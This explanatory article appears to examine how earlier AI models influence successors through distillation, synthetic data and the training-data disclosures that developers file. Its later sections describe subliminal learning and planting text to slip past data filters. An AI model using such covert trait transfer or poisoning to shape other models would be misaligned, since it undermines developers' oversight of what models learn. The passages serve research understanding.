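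DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary because scoring only the written token made training unstable. That score can vary widely between samples. In the three-token example, student A's score is +0.22, +0.20 or −3.0, depending on which token it writes, and only the average over many samples approaches −0.43, the negative of its reverse KL. Using all the probabilities gives that value directly. To avoid storing more than 100,000 probabilities per position for every teacher, DeepSeek saves the teacher's final internal state and recalculates the probabilities from it during training.

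DeepSeek-V4's specialists are closely related to the student, so they belong with the checkpoints rather than the predecessors. Its successor's teachers are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a final distillation stage with over 40 teachers, which may come from different stages of development and may differ from the student in architecture. They could include a finished DeepSeek-V4 model, but the paper doesn't identify them.

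An older model is often weaker than the one that replaces it, so training the new model to match the older model's probabilities could make it worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes training the student on the difference between two versions of the teacher, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. This difference may be useful even if the student is already better than the teacher. If the method works at scale, an old model could pass on the effects of its reinforcement learning without passing on its overall level of ability.

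### Measured gains in Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks. As the number of tasks grew, each one contributed less to each training step. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers, for work such as fixing software, searching the web and completing office tasks, and distilled them into the student.

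NVIDIA did this twice. After the first round, it trained new teachers starting from the improved student, then distilled them together with the earlier ones. In areas with no specialist, the student as it was before distillation served as a teacher, which presumably helped preserve its existing abilities.

The last column gives the share of the original gap between student and teacher that distillation closed:

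| Test | Before distillation | After two rounds | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
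| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On Terminal Bench, the student overtook its teacher. It did especially well on data science tasks, and NVIDIA suggests that it applied skills from the office-work teacher. The gains are large on most tasks that involve a series of actions. But the table doesn't show how much the student would have improved with the same amount of further reinforcement learning.

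#### Preparing the student for its teachers

Some of the gains also depended on first fine-tuning the student briefly on examples of the kind that the teachers had learned from. NVIDIA had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, with different fine-tuning data, and found that distilling the teachers into the student without this step worked poorly. A student's answer might look so unlike the teacher's own writing that the teacher's probabilities were unreliable.

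| Test | Student before | Distillation without preparation | Distillation after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 |

Without the preparation, distillation raised the BrowseComp score by 2 points instead of 13.4. NVIDIA doesn't report results for a student that had the preparation but no distillation, so part of the gain may come from imitating the examples rather than from the teachers' scores. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* avoided a similar stage in its experiments because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation.

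#### The expert questions

Preparation made little difference on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA built the general-reasoning teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the student on 40B tokens of generated text, much of it reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and related models, and giving it further reinforcement learning. NVIDIA thinks the student rarely tried the lines of reasoning the teacher had learned this way. A teacher can only score what the student writes, so on-policy distillation can strengthen a good approach the student already uses occasionally but is much less effective at introducing a new one. This is a reason to also train the student on traces written by a teacher, as Alibaba did in the first phase for its smaller Qwen3 models.

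NVIDIA and DeepSeek also reached opposite conclusions about how much of the teacher's output to use. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, scoring only the token the student wrote worked better on some agentic tests than matching the teacher's probabilities for its top tokens or its whole vocabulary. NVIDIA suspects that the full probabilities add noise when the text is unfamiliar to the teacher. DeepSeek got better results with the full vocabulary, possibly because its specialists had more similar training. But NVIDIA describes its experiments as preliminary, and the companies' training set-ups differ in many other ways.

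### Influence without written text

A count of model-written text gives the teacher no credit for any of this:

| Training method | Writer of the text | Source of the learning signal | Text the teacher wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on a web page | A person | The next token on the page | No teacher |
| Distillation on the same page | A person | The teacher's probabilities | None |
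| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | The teacher | The next token in the answer | All of it |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities | None |

If training tokens were counted only by who or what wrote them, every answer in on-policy distillation would count as the work of a checkpoint of the student, although the teacher's probabilities shape every update. A pretraining corpus written entirely by people would count as 0% synthetic, even if a larger model supplied the target at every position. Measuring a teacher's influence requires counting the tokens it scored as well as those it wrote.

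The count also misses models that helped train the teachers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote reasoning traces for one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers, which then scored Nemotron's own answers. That teacher belongs to the same generation as Nemotron, but some of what it teaches comes from another developer's model.

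## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their generators

NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Meta publish long technical reports on their open models and often name the model that generated a dataset. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their leading models. Much of what they confirm about their generators appears in short documents written to comply with the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013.

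### What the two laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

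Developers have to use a standard form, which the Commission published in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The section on synthetic data asks for four things:

- whether the developer, or someone acting for it, created synthetic data to train the model
- whether that data was text, images, video, audio or something else
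- the names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market
- information about any other models that generated it, including the developer's own unreleased ones

The last item can include a general description of what the unreleased model was trained on. Without that description, a developer could train a private model on a collection of books, have it write textbooks, and train a public model on the textbooks. The books would then not appear in any summary.

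The Commission defines synthetic data here as data for training a model directly on another model's outputs. It gives distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning as examples, and it excludes the use of models to clean or enrich data. On a plain reading, the definition treats the uses of earlier models like this:

| Use of an earlier model | Reported as synthetic data? |
|---|---|
| Choosing web pages | Probably not, because the successor doesn't train on the filter's output |
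| Rewriting web pages | Unclear, because a rewrite could count as new output or as enriched data |
| Writing textbooks, answers or reasoning traces | Yes |
| Scoring a student's tokens | Yes, as distillation |
| Judging answers in reinforcement learning | Yes, as AI feedback |
| Writing a dataset that anyone can download | No, because it belongs under public datasets |

Meta's use of Llama 2 to select pages for Llama 3 would therefore probably not appear in a summary. A developer that trained on FinePhrase, the public corpus generated with SmolLM2, would not have to name SmolLM2 as a generator either. But it would have to name FinePhrase if the corpus made up more than 3% of the public text it used, and a reader could then look up the generator.

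The largest omission is how much of the data is synthetic. The Commission states that developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data. They only choose one of three ranges for the total text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Suppose one company trains on 12 trillion tokens, of which a model wrote 1 billion, and another trains on 60 trillion, of which models wrote 50 trillion. Both would tick the same boxes, although the synthetic share is less than 0.01% for the first and 83% for the second.

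Developers also don't have to report how much synthetic data came from each generator or was used in each stage of training, what it was for, or how they checked it. The ranges describe the data before training starts, so they apparently don't count repeated passes over it. That matters for a model like Phi-4, which was trained on one set of synthetic text almost 14 times.

California's AB 2013 requires even less disclosure about generators. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the law as requiring high-level summaries of the datasets behind generative AI systems. Developers have to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it or what share of the training data it made up.

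OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The page gives the size of the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and video. It covers all of OpenAI's systems at once, so readers can't tell whether synthetic data matters more for one model than for another.

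### OpenAI's named predecessors

OpenAI gives more detail in its European summaries. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, the company names three of its own earlier models as generators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) have the same layout:

| Model | On the EU market | Latest training data | Generators that OpenAI names |
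|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2025 | GPT-5, o-series models, GPT-4 family |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | August 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

For each of the three models, OpenAI names at least one generator with a lower version number, so it uses earlier models to generate training data. It also states that none of the three is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. If so, anything they inherited from those earlier models came through training data, not copied parameters.

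GPT-5.4 generated data for GPT-5.5, and both generated data for GPT-6 Astra. Astra may therefore have learned from GPT-5.4 both directly and through GPT-5.5. NVIDIA, by contrast, relied mostly on other developers' models to generate Nemotron 3 Super's fine-tuning data.

The lists may be incomplete, because OpenAI introduces each one with the word "including". GPT-5.2 is missing from the list for GPT-5.5, for example, but OpenAI may still have used it. Some names are also broad. "GPT-4 family" covers several models, and GPT-5.6 comes in versions called Luna, Terra and Sol. OpenAI doesn't specify which of them wrote data for Astra.

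A generator may also start generating training data around the time of its own release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and gives August 2025 as the latest collection date for GPT-5.2's data. If that date also covers synthetic text, GPT-5 generated its part of the data before its release or within about three weeks after it.

OpenAI adds that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models" to produce data where suitable examples are scarce, such as for particular languages, tasks or formats. It says these models "may be used" to generate examples for following instructions, reasoning, coding, understanding images and other media, safety, and evaluation. The list shows that OpenAI considers synthetic data useful for much of what an assistant does. It is weaker evidence about Astra in particular, because OpenAI says only "may" and uses the same passage word for word in all three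 summaries.

The third-party models would be outside generators, but OpenAI names none of them. The template calls for the names only of general-purpose models on the EU market, so these could be narrower models or models that no one sells there. OpenAI may also have left out names it should have given. It doesn't describe the unnamed models' training data. The template also calls for links to the summaries of the models OpenAI does name, but OpenAI doesn't provide them.

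OpenAI ticks the box for "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text for all three models. So Astra's corpus could be the same size as GPT-5.2's or several times as large, and the share written by earlier models could have risen or fallen.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, also confirms that Anthropic trained the model on synthetic text and images. The template asks for the names of marketed generators, but Anthropic lists only types: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It adds that Anthropic models not on the market generated some of the data.

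That answer does not show whether earlier versions of Claude wrote any of Opus 5's training data. The language models could be finished Claude models, models from other companies, or both. The unreleased models could be checkpoints of Opus 5, specialised versions of an older Claude, or models that Anthropic built only to produce data. Anthropic does not state any purposes. It selects the same top range as OpenAI for the total amount of text.

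The inclusion of speech-to-text models also makes these answers harder to interpret, because a model produces the transcript but the words come from a human speaker. "Synthetic" in this summary therefore covers both text that a model composed and speech that it transcribed. Anthropic may have reported transcription out of caution, because the Commission excludes some similar uses, such as describing images in text.

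Google names a generator in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, stating that it relied on the "externally available Gemini 3 family of models". It adds that it may also use fine-tuned internal models and models that aren't general-purpose, but it doesn't say what it uses the models for.

This answer is circular, because it names the same Gemini 3 family that the summary covers. That family includes Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the EU market in November 2025, and later models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro could have written training text for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would make it a predecessor in the sense used here. But no Gemini 3 model was publicly available when Google first trained Gemini 3 Pro, so its synthetic data must have come from a version that was still internal or from some other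 model. Google doesn't mention Gemini 2.5, the previous generation.

Google gives the same answer for Gemma 4, its open model family of April 2026, in a second summary with the same title (2026). The wording makes more sense here, because a finished Gemini 3 model could have generated data for Gemma 4 over the winter. But since the text is identical in both documents, it is hard to tell whether Google described Gemma 4's data or reused a standard answer.

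The dates Google discloses don't show whether Gemini 3 wrote training text for Gemma 4. The Commission asks when a developer last collected training data, and Google gives a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 for both families. Any text Gemini 3 wrote for Gemma 4 after Gemini 3's public release would date from at least ten months after that cut-off. But the cut-off presumably describes how recent the facts in the data are, not when Google produced the newest text.

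| Model | Named generators | Other generators | Stated purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Internal and third-party models, unnamed | Six broad uses |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | Unreleased Anthropic models, unnamed | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Gemini 3 family | Possibly internal and narrower models | None |
| Gemma 4 family | Gemini 3 family | Possibly internal and narrower models | None |

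Text from earlier models can also enter the training data as user data, which has its own section in the template. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, Google on chats in its Gemini apps, and Anthropic on chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use. These conversations include replies written by a model. If a developer trains on those replies, its new model learns to imitate an earlier one, but the developer may not report any of the text as synthetic. None of the three companies says whether it uses the replies or only what users write.

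Anthropic adds that it may use data from its employees' work with internal-only versions of its models, which could also bring text from unreleased models into the training data.

### Outside assessments

The companies published most of these documents late. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since August 2025 without any meaningful summary. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). Five of the six summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described above are dated July 2026, the month before enforcement began. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-5.2 more than seven months after releasing the model, although the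 Commission wants a summary no later than the release.

The threat of fines therefore seems to have at least got companies to publish documents. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that still had no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects the summaries and gives each one two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their legal rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one, including Claude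 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
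| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have all published summaries, and their grades are close to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The grades are a poor guide to how much a company reveals about its generators, because they cover the whole summary, including the parts on web crawlers, copyright and illegal content. OpenAI names three generators and Anthropic names none, yet their transparency grades differ by only half a step and their usefulness grades are the same.

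The grades also don't account for what a company has published elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4 have the lowest grades in the table, but their technical reports contain far more information about synthetic data than any summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's disclosure about synthetic and other data 26 out of 100 for clarity and 31 for completeness. The assessors note that Anthropic doesn't list the models it used to generate synthetic data. The disclosure's overall transparency score is higher, at 51, because it scores 100 for consistency and correctness, though a very general answer can easily be correct.

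Vague language is a common problem across companies. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises phrases that leave unclear whether a company did something or only might have. It found similar ambiguity in the answers on synthetic data, even though the template has separate fields for it. It also objects to Google's use of one summary for a whole model family, because the models can differ a good deal in how Google trained them.

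The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models help to produce, is older and covers a wider range of questions. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building and releasing a major model. In the December 2025 edition, a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36, compared with 78 for the three leaders (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs). Companies disclosed the least about training data and computing power.

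Anthropic scored zero in that edition for disclosing the sources and purposes of Claude 4's synthetic data. The zero means the information was missing, not that Anthropic used no synthetic data. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI and Google submitted reports on their own models, while the index team had to prepare Anthropic's. Anthropic may have lost points as a result, because a company can supply facts that outsiders can't find. The later summary for Claude Opus 5 adds a little about sources but nothing about purposes.

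### Trade secrets and security

Developers have long defended this kind of secrecy on commercial and safety grounds. OpenAI cited competition and safety in 2023, when it withheld the details of GPT-4's dataset and training method. Microsoft also withheld details about phi-1 for commercial reasons.

The Commission accepted part of the commercial argument. It explains in its notice that the template should protect confidential information about data sources and exactly how companies select data and train their models. The Commission therefore limits the questions on synthetic data mainly to the generators' identities.

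The commercial argument for withholding amounts has some merit, because a competitor that knew the final proportions of a mix like Phi-4's could skip some of the trial runs needed to find them. The argument is much weaker for withholding the names of marketed models. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic and still name some of theirs, and these names are explicitly requested in the template.

The security argument for withholding information is stronger for some details than for others. Someone who knew a developer's source pages and filters could try to plant text that would pass the filters and influence the next model. The exact prompts used in safety training might also help people get around that training. A list of generators, or a rough percentage of synthetic tokens, would help an attacker far less.

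Open Future replies in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* that trade secrets can't be a blanket excuse for withholding information. It argues that copyright holders need to know which works a company used, and that information about datasets can indicate whether they contain personal data. These are good reasons to name human sources and to describe what an unreleased generator was trained on, but they don't by themselves show that the public needs to know how many tokens a generator produced.

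The Commission also mentions two interests that relate more directly to generators. Researchers may want to study a model's limitations and risks, and companies may want to know whether someone else distilled their models. Companies could find out if developers named the generators, but they can't from OpenAI's reference to unnamed third-party models. Researchers would also need to know how much data each generator wrote, because a list of names wouldn't distinguish a generator that wrote a thousand examples from one that wrote a trillion tokens.

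Companies could publish roughly how much synthetic data they use without revealing their methods. NVIDIA's 98% figure for Nemotron-4 340B, for example, would be of very little help to a competitor trying to reproduce the data. But NVIDIA has less reason for secrecy than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from chips and benefits when other companies train more models.

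## What passes from generator to successor

It matters which model generated the training text, partly because a successor can learn more from that text than the developer wanted. A word that the generator uses often is easier to notice than the loss of a rare subject, or a preference about one thing that the successor learned from text about another.

### How rare text disappears

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, one of them about casting bells. A perfect model learns the exact share of every topic and writes 1,000 new pages by sampling from those shares. Each new page has a 0.1% chance of being about bells, so the chance that none of them is comes to

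0.999^1000 = 37%.

If that happens, a second model trained only on the new pages never reads about casting bells, so it won't write about it either. Topics with more pages last longer, but repeating the process wears them down too:

| Pages on the topic at the start | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

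A topic expected to appear only once in a corpus has a 37% chance of being lost in one generation, even if the corpus has a trillion pages.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process *model collapse*. Models lose rare material in the early stage, and by the late stage their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Real models also make errors that the perfect model described here doesn't, because they can't represent or learn their training data exactly.

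The late stage could take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that, in a simple sampling model like this one, the number of generations before only one item is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a web-sized dataset, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. Rare topics can still vanish in the first generation.

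### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. They then gave the model the training text in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 after each one. They fine-tuned the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, and so on for nine generations.

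In "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", each language model was trained on text generated by the previous one. When the training data included none of the original text, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points, and a prompt about medieval church architecture led the ninth generation to write a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

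The later models wrote more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, as the bell example suggests. But they also wrote some text that the original would never have produced, because each generation learned the previous one's mistakes.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so makes rare wording less likely to appear. Even so, the decline may not have continued indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the experiment and found that perplexity first rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

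### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that model collapse depends on throwing away the old data. They trained series of small language models (9M to 125M parameters) on a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch. In one version of the experiment the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier stories.

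Replacing the original stories with model-generated ones made successive models worse at predicting the original kind of story. Adding the generated stories to the originals kept performance level or improved it. This held for every model size tested. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly.

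The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. After *n* generations,

error when replacing = c × n,

error when adding = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where c depends on the noise in the data and the number of examples per generation. When data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training set, so its random error has 1/*i* of the effect, and squaring that gives 1/*i*². The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

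| Generations | Error when replacing | Error when adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 1c |
| 10 | 10c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 1.63c |

Although the error in this formula is limited, it still ends up 64% higher than it was for the first model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Results can also be good on average and still lack details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, adding data preserved major features, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

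### Which case resembles real training

For pretraining, developers keep the human text they have collected and mostly add to it rather than replace it with generated text. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Even Phi-4, which used generated exercises heavily, was trained on trillions of tokens of human text.

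However, developers select a mix of their data for each model, and the share of human text in it can fall. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample. The error seems to stabilise in these experiments too, although no one had proved that it must.

Post-training looks more like replacement, since checkpoints of Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B generated most of the examples for later rounds. But Meta restarted from the pretrained model each round, which limits how far errors can build up. Meta and Nvidia also selected among the generated answers, whereas the bell example had no selection. Selection can keep wrong answers out, but it may reduce variety further if the reward model gives higher scores to one way of writing.

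Schaeffer and colleagues compared the assumptions of earlier studies with actual practice. They expect models to lose some rare material but not to decline catastrophically, though they can't say how much will be lost or how quickly. The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues found that just one generation of training on mixtures with generated textbooks produced a pattern that theories of collapse predict, but mixtures with rephrased web pages did not.

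### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

A generator can also pass on a trait that its text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced it with a 7B Qwen model and a 4B Gemma model:

1. They gave a chat model an instruction such as "You love cats." This model was the teacher.
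2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removed any answer that referred to the animal.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the same chat model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. They asked this student 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite animal.

For many animals, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than the original model did, although it had trained only on numbers.

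#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In simplified form, let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

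δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, and the preference can come along. If the two models started from different parameters, δ doesn't correspond to any particular change in the student and the argument no longer applies.

Blank and colleagues describe the change as a direction in the model's internal activity. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The direction also helped predict which preferences would transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the direction to the original Qwen model didn't produce the preference, and the students didn't learn that preference from the numbers either.

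The signal in each text is weak. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. That is still few compared with the 7 million in Nemotron 3 Super's fine-tuning set. The signal is also spread unevenly within each text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that in text from a Qwen model that preferred owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the measured difference between biased and neutral prompts.

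#### How large the effect is

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which similarities between teacher and student matter. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families and measured how much probability a student gave to the target animal when prompted for a preference. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

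The middle column gives the share of students that scored higher than every control. The last column gives the median increase in percentage points among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect where few students beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160M parameters** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
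| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1B parameters** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial parameters, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial parameters, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
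| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. In OLMo, pairs that began pretraining with the same random parameters but learned from different corpora showed no stronger an effect than pairs that differed in both. The large effects occurred when teacher and student came from the same *pretrained* model.

These are small models with harmless preferences, and other traits may behave differently. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Researchers still disagree about the conditions under which subliminal learning occurs. Blank and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added parameters with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Tang and colleagues produced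 it in Pythia without added parameters or an adaptive optimizer.

#### Numbers and ordinary prose

It is also unclear what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a model turns a preference into more or less arbitrary changes in the numbers it generates, which only a very similar model can trace back to the preference. This would explain why shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in earlier studies. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number appeared. The new sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. This suggests that in some models, much of the signal lies in slight differences in how often the teacher uses each number.

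Rephrased text can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to their favourite animal, and students from the same model acquired the preference when trained on the paraphrases. This happened even when a teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased a sentence calling them vicious bullies. A check that a paraphrase preserves the original meaning would accept all of this text.

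Preferences may also pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered text. Such text can contain real hints that a filter misses, and any model could learn from them.

### Checkpoints, predecessors and outside generators

The condition on starting models separates the three kinds of generator fairly well, with one complication. A predecessor and its successor may or may not come from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek's models include both cases:

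| Generator | Successor | Same pretrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Dev2, a checkpoint | Dev3, the next stage of R1 | Yes, DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-V3, a predecessor | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, a predecessor | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 checkpoints, outside generators here | The R1-Distill Qwen and Llama models | No |

If the number experiments apply to these models, hidden preferences would pass most easily in the first two rows, though no one has shown that any did. DeepSeek checked the text for errors and poor formatting, not for statistical traces of a preference, so its checks wouldn't rule this out.

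Most new flagship models seem to belong in the third row. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that, as far as they knew, no leading model had started from its predecessor's parameters. Their examples included GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI likewise states that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are not modifications of earlier models. These statements make separate starting points likely, but two released models could still have started from the same unreleased pretrained model.

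An outside generator shares a starting point with the successor only if both were built on the same open model. This happens, for example, when a developer fine-tunes Qwen's pretrained weights on answers from Qwen's own chat model.

#### When the teacher scores the text

The starting model matters much less in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for bears by fine-tuning it on documents about how much people love them. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers removed those that mentioned bears and used the teacher's probabilities to train the student on the rest. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. At the end of training, students that shared a starting model with their teacher had no consistent advantage.

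Part of the reason is that the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at each position, even though the text never mentions bears, and the student learns to match it. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal-name tokens out of the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities, much less of the preference transferred. Almost none of it passed from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one.

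So the transfer between different models was mostly direct imitation, through probabilities that filtering the text can't remove. A finished predecessor that scores its successor's answers could pass on a preference this way even if the successor was pretrained from scratch. Direct imitation also takes less text, since a few hundred distinct passages, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

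### Visible habits and OpenAI's goblins

Most copying needs no hidden signal, because next-token training on a generator's text makes the successor more likely to use the phrases the generator uses often. The best-measured case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins through several GPT-5 models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common.

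The habit of mentioning creatures such as goblins began with a reward rather than imitation. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as other responses. During training, the habit also grew by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction.

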